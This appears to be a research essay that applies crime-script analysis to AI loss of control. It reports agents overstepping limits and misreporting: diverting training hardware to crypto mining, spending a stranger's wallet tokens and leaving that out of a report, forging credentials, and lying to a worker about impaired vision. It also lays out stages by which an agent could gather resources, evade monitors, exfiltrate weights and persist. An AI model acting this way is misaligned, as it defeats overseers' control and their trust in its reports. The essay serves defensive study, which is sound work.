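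The study is strong evidence that one physical obstacle, fitted to every new car, can prevent a lot of crime even though some offenders adapt. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* examined about fifty years of vehicle crime in England and Wales and concluded that security had a marked effect, but that it had not worked everywhere and was probably not the only cause of the fall in car crime.

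### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Situational prevention can reduce crime beyond the places, times or targets that a measure was supposed to protect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. It can also displace crime, and critics often say that blocking a crime in one place only moves it elsewhere.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for displacement and diffusion in 102 evaluations of situational prevention. The evaluations contained 574 observations, because many tested for several kinds of either effect. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved.

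The percentages are shares of observations, not projects. Each evaluation had between five and six observations, so the share of projects with any displacement could be well above 26 percent. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the original studies had designs too weak to support a confident answer. The Center advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement if it takes a form they did not think to look for.

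Even so, the review is strong evidence against the claim that displacement is inevitable and cancels out the gains. Two reviews of related measures support this conclusion. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed police operations in targeted areas and concluded that diffusion was more likely than displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which reviewed measures covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon. All this evidence concerns human offenders, many of whom would have to give up a familiar place or method to switch.

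### Physical and perceptual measures

A physical measure, such as a car immobiliser, works whatever the offender knows, believes or wants. A thief who has never heard of immobilisers still can't hot-wire a car that has one. A perceptual measure, such as a warning sign, works only by influencing what the offender decides to do, so it has no effect on a thief who doesn't read it or doesn't care.

Clarke's 1983 definition of situational prevention, reprinted in *Refresher*, a web guide to policing research, included both reducing opportunities and increasing risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". The 25 techniques do not separate these two aims, although other classifications come closer. For instance, *Developing an alternative formulation of SCP principles* regroups the measures under 11 principles according to how each is supposed to influence the offender.

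The measures that increase effort are the only group of the five that is mainly physical. A locked door, a missing tool or a closed exit stops the next action from succeeding. A visible obstacle may also discourage the attempt, but it can work without doing so.

Measures that reduce rewards work partly by physical means and partly by changing what the offender expects. A burglar cannot take jewellery from a shop window if the shop moves it to a vault overnight. An ink tag ruins a stolen shirt whether or not the thief knew about it, but it prevents the theft only if the thief expects the damage. Concealing a target is unusual because it relies on the offender's ignorance, and it stops working once the offender learns where the target is.

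Measures that increase the risk to offenders deter them only if they perceive that risk. A camera, for example, deters only people who know it is there and mind being seen. Detection can still stop an offender who is unaware of it if someone responds. A silent alarm can bring a guard to a burglar who didn't know it existed, provided that someone is monitoring the alarm and can arrive in time. A prevention plan should therefore specify whether each monitoring measure is meant to deter the offender or to summon someone who can intervene.

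Measures against provocations and excuses depend mainly on perception in a broad sense, which includes feelings and conscience as well as beliefs. Polite service calms only people who can become angry, and a code of conduct works only on those who care about following it or fear the consequences of breaking it. There are exceptions here too. A fence between rival fans keeps them apart even if it doesn't calm them.

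A recent case from the United States involved both kinds of measure. Many Hyundai and Kia cars had no immobilisers, and videos on social media showed people how to steal these cars. In February 2023 the companies began offering owners a software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without the key, and a window sticker to deter thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares insurance claims for cars with and without the upgrade, adjusting for differences such as model, driver age and state. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole car, but 50 percent more vandalism claims.

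The Institute suggests that thieves broke into upgraded cars by mistake and damaged them while trying and failing to steal them. If so, the software stopped many thieves whom the sticker had not deterred. This comparison is weaker than the Dutch one, because owners chose whether to get the upgrade and may have differed in ways the insurance data don't record. But fewer thefts and more damage are what we would expect if the physical measure worked better than the perceptual one.

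Thieves' perceptions may have had more influence on the cars without the upgrade. Theft claims for these cars also fell in 2024, and the Institute thinks that publicity and the spread of the upgrade may have deterred thieves from trying to steal either kind of car. This would be a diffusion of benefits, although the craze may have been fading anyway. Such diffusion depends on offenders being unsure which targets are protected. In the Netherlands, where a licence plate shows roughly how old a car is, thieves could more easily pick out the unprotected cars.

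Physical measures are the safer choice against an offender whose beliefs and fears are hard to establish, as may well be true of AI agents. But these measures still depend on the people who install and operate them. For example, IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) explains that the anti-theft software activates only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and many drivers are used to pressing the switch on the door handle instead.

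## Existing stage models of AI loss of control and what a script adds

Loss of control means that no one can direct or stop an AI system. Researchers who study it have mostly borrowed computer security's models of the stages of an attack rather than crime scripts.

### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The defence company Lockheed Martin developed the Cyber Kill Chain to deal with well-funded groups that broke into networks repeatedly, often for years, to steal sensitive information. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the name from US military doctrine, in which a kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the effects of the strike. Their version has seven phases:

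1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and chooses targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder hides malicious code in something harmless-looking, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the intruder sends it, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs on the victim's computer.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: the infected computer connects to one that the intruder controls.
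7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, which is usually to copy data.

Defenders then make a grid pairing each phase with six kinds of response: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In the exploitation phase, for example, a software patch denies the intruder an opening, while a monitoring program may only detect the attempt. If defenders catch an intruder in a late phase, Hutchins and colleagues want them to reconstruct the earlier phases, because each is a chance to stop the next attempt.

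Hutchins and colleagues also claim that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain. This is true of a single attempt by a single route, but the intruders they describe try repeatedly. They make a better argument about the effort that defences demand of an intruder. An intruder with a new exploit may reuse old tools in other phases, where defenders can still recognise them. Defences at every phase therefore force the intruder to change everything at once.

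ATT&CK is a catalogue of methods that attackers have used, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as obtaining passwords. F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?* warns that the columns are independent, so reading across a row does not describe an attack. A companion format, Attack Flow, adds order by linking techniques in a diagram.

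MITRE encourages others to adapt the catalogue, and *MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, explains its design partly to help people who want to build similar ones. AI agents are an obvious subject for a new catalogue. The AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* points out that ATT&CK covers human attackers, and that MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems doesn't cover an agent that is itself the threat.

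### A threat matrix for rogue agents

By April 2026 a cybersecurity specialist had posted one such adaptation, *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. The author treats a rogue agent as a malicious insider, sorts 25 techniques into six tactics, and labels each technique by how far agents have got with it. Agents have completed "full" techniques from start to finish and have done part of each "partial" one. "Theoretical" techniques come from the literature, and "proposed" ones are the author's own ideas.

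| Tactic | What the agent is trying to do | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its monitors | 2 full, 2 partial |
| Defence evasion | Get past logs, filters and human oversight | 4 partial |
| Resource acquisition | Obtain information, money, computing power or human help | 1 full, 3 partial |
| Exfiltration | Copy weights or data to outside machines | 1 full, 1 partial |
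| Replication | Run copies on new machines | 3 partial, 1 theoretical |
| Persistence | Survive attempts to shut it down | 2 partial, 1 theoretical, 4 proposed |

The evidence is thinnest for replication and persistence, where an agent would be hardest to stop. Even the four "full" labels show only what a model can do. All of them cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a state-sponsored group directed Anthropic's Claude model. The author also cautions that evaluators often explicitly told agents to perform the technique being tested.

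The labels also go out of date quickly. The author based them on published evaluations, many at least a year old, and recommends rechecking them with every major model release. The matrix lists previously tested models as having failed at complex, multi-stage exploits. A few months later, agents in the July attack on Hugging Face combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026).

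The author assumes that the agent already has goals that conflict with its developer's, and that it is at least as capable as the best current models. The matrix specifies no starting point. Each technique applies only if the agent has the tools and access the technique requires. The tactics are ordered roughly from least to most serious, but they can overlap or occur at the same time.

These choices make the matrix usable for almost any system, but they leave out the connections between techniques. For example, the matrix shows that agents can find passwords, but not whether a password found in one place would let an agent do anything further. An analyst has to work that out for each system.

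### A profile of a power-seeking agent

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for ways outsiders could detect loss of control from public and semi-public information. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists and profiled a power-seeking agent with the Diamond Model, which security analysts use to describe an attacker. The model has four corners: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. An analyst can leave some corners blank, which is useful when the attacker's intentions are unknown.

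In their profile, the adversary is an advanced AI agent, possibly with copies, that preserves itself as a means to some other goal. Its capability grows as it obtains more computing power. Its infrastructure includes computers, network connections, money and stored copies of its weights, though it might avoid the need to copy its weights by buying access to commercial models under a false name. The first victim is the developer, followed by cloud companies and then the public. The agent takes resources wherever it can get them rather than singling out victims.

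Bollinger and colleagues explain where the model fits AI agents badly. Analysts usually map a human group's associates and infer its intentions from its ideology. An agent has no associates or ideology, although in the early stages analysts can trace it to the developer that trained it. Human campaigns also take weeks or months, while an agent might gather resources in hours. Some of the most revealing signs, such as unusual use of a developer's computers, appear only in private records.

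The profile gives no order of events. Bollinger and colleagues accompany it with a short hypothetical story of how an escape might unfold. In the story, an agent in a developer's research systems expects an evaluation to lead to its modification or shutdown. It obtains more computing power through requests that look legitimate, and copies its weights to outside machines. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The story resembles a crime script more than the diamond does because it has a setting, a sequence and people who could have intervened, but it lacks evidence for each step.

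Some models of loss of control do not have stages in this sense. The warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, for example, measure how serious the situation has become, from a pattern of incidents to a fundamental breakdown of control, rather than identifying what an agent has to do next.

### Crime scripts in cybersecurity

In 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, recommended crime scripts for describing cyber attacks. It considers the Kill Chain too rigid for many attacks, and Attack Flow diagrams thorough but daunting for people without technical training. A script in everyday language would let more people understand an attack and help defenders find places to disrupt it. Talos would use scripts alongside ATT&CK rather than replace it.

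Its example is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone impersonates a manager and asks an employee for an urgent payment. One of its researchers belongs to a small sports club whose treasurer received such a message and became suspicious because the tone was slightly wrong. Fraudsters used to focus on larger businesses because they had to research each victim by hand. AI can do much of this work, which makes small targets worthwhile.

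Talos divides the fraud into seven steps and suggests ways to disrupt them. In the first four, the fraudster researches targets. Defenders could plant fictitious organisations online and block anyone who writes to them. In the fifth, the fraudster writes a convincing message. AI companies could look for signs that someone is using their models to write such messages in bulk. Talos thinks the sixth step, delivery, is the best place to intervene, because email providers can limit or block suspicious accounts. At the seventh step, the victim's organisation can require a verified purchase order or delay the payment.

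The plan involves email providers, AI companies and bookkeeping rules, and requiring a purchase order works however convincing the message is. Talos mentions that the fraudster will quickly launder the money, but proposes nothing to prevent it. A script helps with the aftermath only if the analyst treats the aftermath as part of the offence. The AI in this example is also a tool for a human offender, so the article doesn't show that the method works when the AI is the offender.

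### The same sequence in four formats

The differences between these formats are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose an agent has to finish a long calculation but has used up its computing allowance. It finds an engineer's login in a shared folder, uses it to start extra servers and completes the calculation. The accounts department pays the first bill without question. A month later, an accountant asks about the second. The engineer changes the password, but nobody switches off the servers.

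| | Cyber Kill Chain | Threat matrix | Diamond profile | Crime script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fixed phases, several of them empty here | Loose escalation | None | From the exhausted allowance to the forgotten servers |
| Roles | Intruder and defender | Agent; defenders appear through suggested measures | Agent and victim | Agent, engineer, accounts staff |
| Conditions | Success in earlier phases | Whatever access a technique needs | The agent's abilities and resources | A readable login that still works and can start servers |
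| Non-technical steps | Few, chiefly deceiving users | Some, such as hiring people | Money, as part of infrastructure | Paying one bill and questioning the next |
| Aftermath | None beyond the intruder's objective | The agent's own survival | Harm to victims | Changed password, servers still running |

The Kill Chain fits this case least well because its early phases describe an outsider getting malicious code into a network, whereas this agent is already inside and needs only a login. The threat matrix fits better because it was designed with insiders in mind.

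The comparison somewhat overstates the crime script's advantage. A competent investigator would talk to the accountant whichever format they used, and could put the whole story in an ordinary incident report. The script helps because its template reminds the analyst to cover preparation and aftermath.

### Whether a script only renames a kill chain

There is a good case that existing stage models already do what a crime script would, and that renaming "reconnaissance" as "preparation" would add nothing. Hutchins and colleagues knew of Willison and Siponen's work on employee fraud, and cited situational crime prevention as another model that assigns controls to the phases of an offence. Their grid of phases and responses serves much the same purpose as Cornish's pairing of scenes with measures. The LessWrong matrix already includes non-technical measures, such as identity checks on odd-job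 websites and human approval of an agent's payments. Its author concludes that once an agent runs on outside machines, only cloud companies can see it and shut it down.

Security formats also have advantages that a script would lose. A shared catalogue lets companies describe incidents in the same terms, whereas the 21 people who scripted Dehghanniri's robbery video produced very different accounts. A simple chain also lends itself to calculation. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, model an incident like the July attack as five events that must all happen:

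P(incident) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The terms are the probabilities that an agent takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score, escapes its test environment, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection. Each is conditional on the events before it. In Ozer and colleagues' simulation, strengthening four kinds of control together reduced the probability of an incident from 2.5 to 0.3 percent. They chose the inputs themselves, so these figures do not predict real incidents, but they allow a comparison that a prose script would not. A fluent story can also make an escape seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

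The case for scripts is strongest at the start of a sequence. Lemieux and Abouzeid discuss an OpenAI model that had to find earnings data during training. When it could not get the data by ordinary means, it searched for other people's leaked access keys, used one, failed again and made up nine values. They argue that the easiest point to intervene was between the first failure and the search for keys, when a developer can reward the model for stopping safely. A kill chain that begins with reconnaissance would miss this point, because the agent has not yet started looking for a target.

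Scripts can also include people and organisations outside the developer. Lemieux and Abouzeid object that the word "misalignment" focuses attention on the developer and hides the other parties whose safeguards failed. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. The easiest intervention there was to check identities when someone opens an account, which is the platform's responsibility.

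Sometimes the decisive steps are not technical. Bollinger and colleagues describe a second kind of threat, in which an institution gives an agent authority over, for example, military supplies. The agent pursues its targets too aggressively, staff accept its explanations, and the institution gradually becomes dependent on it. Because nobody breaks in, the Kill Chain covers little of this process. A script could include the reviewer who stops checking the agent's work and the manager who could restore the checks.

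Easier reading is a weaker argument for scripts for now, because Talos offers no test of whether people understand them better than diagrams. It is fairer to judge a script by whether it reveals a useful measure that the other formats missed. In the server example, the script suggests giving the agent a legitimate way to request more computing time, and checking for leftover servers after a login has been misused. The LessWrong matrix has measures to block or detect unapproved servers, but neither of these. They could easily be added to the matrix, so the benefit is real but modest. It makes sense to use a script for the sequence and the people involved, and catalogue entries for the technical details of each scene.

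### No full script of AI power-seeking yet

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full crime script of AI power-seeking in the research literature, but several works come close. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) borrows from situational prevention to test whether agents take fewer shortcuts when a note tells them that a human auditor reviews every file change. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers how an agent might plan a crime and hire people to carry out parts of it. The five-stage chain by Ozer and colleagues assigns a main control to each stage, but doesn't specify who is involved or what happens afterwards.

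Lemieux and Abouzeid come closest to writing a full script. They compare 18 incidents with 11 families of criminological theory, and refer to an "API-key script" for the earnings data case and an "AISI script" for the test with invented identities. They list the main steps of the earnings data case in order and identify the cheapest intervention in each script, but they don't write out either script scene by scene, with the participants and conditions for each.

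## A script for acquiring money, computing power and access

An AI agent that exceeds its limits usually needs something it doesn't yet have, such as a login, money or more computing power. A crime script can divide the process of acquiring it into five scenes. The script as a whole is hypothetical, but real cases and tests support several of its scenes.

| Scene | Conditions | Guardians | Possible measures |
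|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what is available | The agent can see accounts, budgets or machines, or can search for them | Operator, system administrators | Conceal targets: show the agent only what its task needs |
| Gaining a usable identity or credential | Someone accepts the agent, or a login it holds, as entitled to act | Manager, bank, task platform | Control access: logins that expire. Reduce anonymity: a named person behind each account |
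| Obtaining the resource | The account has money or capacity left, and nobody refuses | Operator, bank, cloud provider | Harden targets: spending limits, and a second approval for large requests |
| Converting it | A seller accepts what the agent has to offer | Payment company, cloud provider | Control access: payments only to approved sellers |
| Keeping it | Someone goes on paying the bills, and nobody takes the resource back | Accounts staff, cloud provider, auditors | Deny benefits: resources that expire with the task. Formal surveillance: regular inventories |

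Conversion makes this script a loop. Money can buy computing power, and a login to one system may lead to a login for another, so the agent can return to the first scene with more than it had before. A joyrider's script, by contrast, normally ends when he abandons the car. Conversion is also a useful point to intervene, because money is worth little to an agent if no cloud company will accept it.

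The cast can include people who don't know what they are part of. Grey and Segerie recount a 2023 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision to get a worker's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker was on a task platform, a website where people hire others for small jobs.

An agent can go through the scenes on at least three tracks. It can request resources through proper channels, divert them within its operator's organisation, or take or earn them outside it.

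On the request track, the agent asks for a resource and someone approves the request. Grey and Segerie imagine an AI system that manages a company's supply chain. It might want backup suppliers in case of disruption and its own computers to respond faster, and a purchasing manager could reasonably agree to both. The escape story by Bollinger and colleagues also begins with requests that look legitimate. Both examples are hypothetical. Real cases would be hard to find, because nobody has a reason to report an approved request as an incident.

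### Training hardware diverted to mining

A real case of diversion involved ROME, an agent for software work that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for digital coins.

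The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations came and went over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. In one episode it had also opened a channel from a cloud server to an outside address. The agent had not been asked to do either of these things and did not need to do them to complete its tasks.

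The early scenes of the script took almost no effort here because the agent was already running code on valuable hardware and didn't have to find a target or obtain a login. Conversion was harder, because mining for coins normally involves contacting outside machines, and that traffic revealed the mining. If the training servers had been able to reach only approved addresses, the mining would probably have failed, whatever the reason for it.

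It is unclear why the agent mined cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called the mining a "side hustle", which suggests that the agent wanted money. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent made no conscious decision and describes the mining as a way to get a high score in training. This is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the tasks did not require mining. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training but doesn't say what goal it served. Its account gives no amounts and doesn't mention the agent receiving or spending any coins. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can divert hardware without being told to, but not that this agent was trying to become rich or independent.

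The researchers responded by creating training examples in which an agent faces similar temptations and acts safely. In criminological terms, they tried to reform the offender, although the firewall, which was part of the setting, had detected the problem.

### Tokens taken from a stranger's wallet

An incident at OpenAI began on the request track and ended outside it. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get it running on a test version of the Ethereum network. This required paying fees in test tokens, which have little real value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the instructions gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens.

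The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which work rather like passwords, and found one with enough tokens to pay the fees. According to the logs, it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

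This is displacement within a single task, from a proper channel to a stranger's wallet. The harm was slight because the tokens had little value, but the sequence would look much the same with real money. OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests, and monitoring that alerts security staff at once if a model goes online without permission. The protections block the search for a wallet, and the immediate alerts give staff a chance to act as guardians, which they can't do if they find out three months later.

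Agents can take access as well as money. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes, among the other incidents that OpenAI disclosed, models that were supposed to look up public data but instead broke into live systems with forged credentials and copied non-public records. People also appear to have built some agents for theft, such as one that *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes as recruiting other agents for cryptocurrency mining, but these are cases of misuse.

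### Whether an agent can pay its own way

Taking a few tokens is much easier than earning a steady income. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents support and copy themselves outside human control. Grey and Segerie, who cite METR's work, divide this into making money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles such as security measures. Only the first two belong to acquisition, so running a copy on the acquired machines needs a separate script.

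In September 2025, Grey and Segerie thought the remaining barriers were mainly identity checks, lasting installations and realistic security. They also noted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had about a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, while replication was thought to require weeks of work. Bollinger and colleagues reported that this task length had passed four hours by early 2026 and was doubling roughly every seven months.

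Identity checks have also become a weaker barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the tasks that self-replication requires, and published results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. BABL AI's summary, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, mentions growing success at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks. The law firm CMS notes that AISI saw the improvement in obtaining computing power and money only in controlled, simplified environments. A real bank may check more carefully than a simulated one. However, the models AISI tested are now at least a year old.

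Whether an agent could live on its earnings is partly a matter of arithmetic. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, running the model, paying for outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent has broken even, but they do show that a small margin could decide whether one does.

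Evidence on better-paid work is mixed. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects with a reported success rate of only 2.5 percent, but that result dates from 2025. A newer test, *FINCOSMOS* (2026), gave ten investment tasks to four general-purpose agents and a model without tools, with three attempts at each task. None of the 150 sessions, 120 of them by agents, produced acceptable work. In 25 of the agent sessions, the agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted, and in 14 of those it also kept to the permitted data and tested the strategy without using information from the future. But the agent's trades could not reproduce its reported returns in any of those 14 sessions.

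An agent that wants money only has to satisfy the customer, not meet this demanding standard. In *FINCOSMOS*, the investor signed off in 23 percent of the sessions, although all of those sessions failed a programmed check. An agent might therefore collect fees for bad work, at least until clients noticed.

Agents have also finished commercially useful work in the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Bollinger and colleagues report that this cost about $1,000, and that the agent reorganised its work partway through and cut its running costs to a tenth without anyone suggesting it. The test didn't measure whether the app could earn back its cost. Qu and colleagues complain that hardly any benchmark measures revenue and costs together, so nobody can say with much confidence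 how close agents are to breaking even.

Breaking even matters less on the other tracks. When an agent diverts its operator's hardware, the operator pays most of the costs in the equation. An agent that needs money for a single task, like the one that used the stranger's wallet, doesn't need a profitable business either. The equation shows when an agent could fund itself, which is much harder than causing a loss.

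### Banks, cloud providers and the problem of identity

The law makes banks guardians. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that US rules require a bank to have procedures that give it a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. When someone requests a loan for a company, the bank can look the company up in a state registry, find out who manages it and ask them to confirm that the person has authority. No equivalent infrastructure exists yet for AI agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, similarly notes that anti-money-laundering rules assume that a human holds the account.

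*SoK* proposes that whoever deploys an agent should complete the identity check and that the company running the payment infrastructure should monitor transactions. The agent would count as an automated process, not a customer. This arrangement seems sensible for an agent that its owner registers openly. It would be less effective against an agent using a login it found, since the bank would think the login's rightful owner was using it.

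Checking more than the account holder's identity could help stop an agent from spending money through a login it found. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends "Know Your Agent" procedures, which cover who stands behind an agent, what it can do, which accounts and spending limits it has, and how someone can revoke its authority. They also cover the evidence linking a particular payment to a user's instruction. An agent with a found login might pass the identity check, but the login wouldn't give it that evidence.

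Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid banks, because whoever has a wallet's cryptographic key controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets essential to a self-sustaining agent, and point out that some companies already accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models and for cloud computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects that a wallet gives an agent automation but not independence, since operators can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. Qu and colleagues likewise say that an agent with money remains tied to a particular host, or to an account that requires an identity, and that shutting down the host can disable the agent however much money it has.

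If the bank is absent, the cloud provider becomes the most important guardian, because it sells the computing power that the agent wants the money for. Bollinger and colleagues point out that only a few companies worldwide run the most capable models, so most agents that need one have to go through them. These companies can see unusual bills and patterns of use. However, customers can currently buy access to models under false names, and the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to tell apart from legitimate automated traffic. If a provider knows who its customers are, it can at least ask them about an unusual bill.

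### When no single step breaks a rule

Suppose a company lets each department head approve up to 20 extra servers for an agent. The agent gives five department heads honest reasons for needing more servers, and each approves 20. Every request and approval was proper, but the agent now controls 100 extra servers, a total that nobody chose and perhaps nobody knows about.

AI systems can learn to gather resources in this way without anyone rewarding them for it. Grey and Segerie describe an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek and scored points only for hiding from or finding each other. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers. This was good play and would count as an offence only if someone had reserved the blocks for another use.

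Crime script analysis is hard to apply to lawful acquisition because Cornish's method starts from a defined offence. The analyst uses the offence to work out where the script leads and which earlier steps matter. Without one, almost any request for a server could be a preparatory step, and measures against all such requests would mostly obstruct useful work.

One remedy is to script a breach of authorisation instead of a crime. An agent commits a breach when it obtains, uses or keeps a resource beyond the amount, purpose or period allowed by someone entitled to grant it. This definition doesn't depend on criminal law, financial loss or the agent's intentions.

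The definition fits the wallet case well. The model plainly had no permission to spend the tokens, though a lawyer might dispute whether nearly worthless tokens behind a public phrase can be stolen. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI drew the same lesson and thought the main risk was that the model would replace the account holder's permission with its own view of what was harmless. The definition also covers ROME, whose operators had supplied the processors for training, not mining.

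A breach can also be easy to check for. *Bank-World* (2026) tested models on 50 banking tasks in 1,600 attempts, and the models sometimes made payments without a matching approval. Software can compare each payment with its approval before the money moves and refuse any payment that doesn't match, which is a physical measure, like a car immobiliser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends putting such limits in the authorisation layer, the part of a system that decides whether to allow each request.

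The definition is less helpful when instructions are vague. Someone who asks an agent to get an app running may be happy for it to request free tokens without having said so. Requiring explicit permission for everything would make the agent keep stopping to ask about trivial things, but letting it do whatever the instructions don't forbid leaves it to judge what is harmless, which is what went wrong with the wallet. A workable compromise is to let agents use free or cheap resources from listed sources and require permission for anything else.

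Crime script analysis is weakest on the request track, where the agent has permission for everything it does. An analyst can still cover some of these cases by treating approval as invalid if the agent obtained it with false information. For example, the agent that published the iPhone app made up a phone number for Apple's review process. This rule doesn't cover the agent with 100 servers, because it told the truth.

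US banking law deals with a similar problem. Banks must report large cash transactions, and some customers split a large deposit into several small ones to avoid a report. Each deposit is lawful by itself, so the law forbids splitting them for that purpose. Applying this rule to AI agents would require proving their purpose, which is difficult even in the well-recorded case of ROME. A limit on the total avoids this difficulty. If the company caps the agent at 60 servers across all departments, the system can refuse the fourth request for exceeding the cap, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

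A total limit works only if someone sets it in advance and keeps to it. In the institutional dependence that Bollinger and colleagues describe, the limits rise to match what the system does, and there may never be a distinct incident to investigate. They suggest watching for when such a system starts to acquire computing power, network access or financial instruments outside the institution without permission. That would be a clear breach and leave traces visible to outsiders. Before then, the best safeguard is probably to make grants of authority expire and have someone who doesn't depend on the system review everything it holds before they are renewed.

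## A script for escape and self-replication

An agent that has obtained money or extra servers may still be running where its operators can switch it off. It escapes when it acts beyond the boundary they set, whether or not its weights leave their machines. There may be a boundary around a sandbox, the developer's internal network or each of them, so an agent may have to cross more than one.

The script for escape also has five scenes. As with acquisition, the whole script is hypothetical, but tests and real cases support parts of it.

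| Scene | Conditions | Guardians | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to leave | The agent can do something outside that it can't do inside, or staying means a shutdown | Whoever writes the task, the team that trains the model | Reduce frustration and stress: tasks the agent may leave unfinished |
| A path across the boundary | A connection carries whatever the agent has to send | Network administrators, monitoring programs | Screen exits: approved destinations, a cap on uploads |
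| A foothold outside | An outside account or machine accepts the agent's commands | Owner of the outside system, cloud provider | Harden targets: prompt repair of known flaws. Control access: logins that expire |
| A working copy | Weights, supporting software and suitable hardware are in one place | Cloud provider, owner of the machine | Deny benefits: encrypted weights that won't run elsewhere |
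| Continued operation | Nobody switches the machines off | Developer, cloud provider, owner of the machine | Formal surveillance: regular checks of which models are running |

The acquisition script can supply the foothold, such as a login, and the money to pay for machines.

In the fourth scene, the agent replicates itself by setting up a working copy of the model on other machines. This includes copying the weights to a place the operators don't control (exfiltration), but a weight file does nothing by itself. The new machine also needs enough memory, a program that runs the model, and the software that turns the model into an agent.

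### Three tracks

An escape can follow at least three tracks. On the exfiltration track, the model's weights leave its developer's machines. On the remote-action track, the model keeps running on those machines while the agent acts on the outside world. On the human track, a person takes the model or releases it.

| Scene | Exfiltration | Remote action | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to leave | The agent's | The agent's | Skipped: the person has the reason |
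| A path across the boundary | Must carry a very large file | Must carry only commands and replies | Skipped by the agent: the person carries the file out or publishes it |
| A foothold outside | A machine that can run the model | Any account or system that takes commands | The person's own hardware |
| A working copy | Needed | Skipped | The person installs it |
| Continued operation | On outside machines | On the developer's machines | For as long as the person likes |

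Only the exfiltration track requires the agent to get through every scene. It is the track in the escape story by Bollinger and colleagues.

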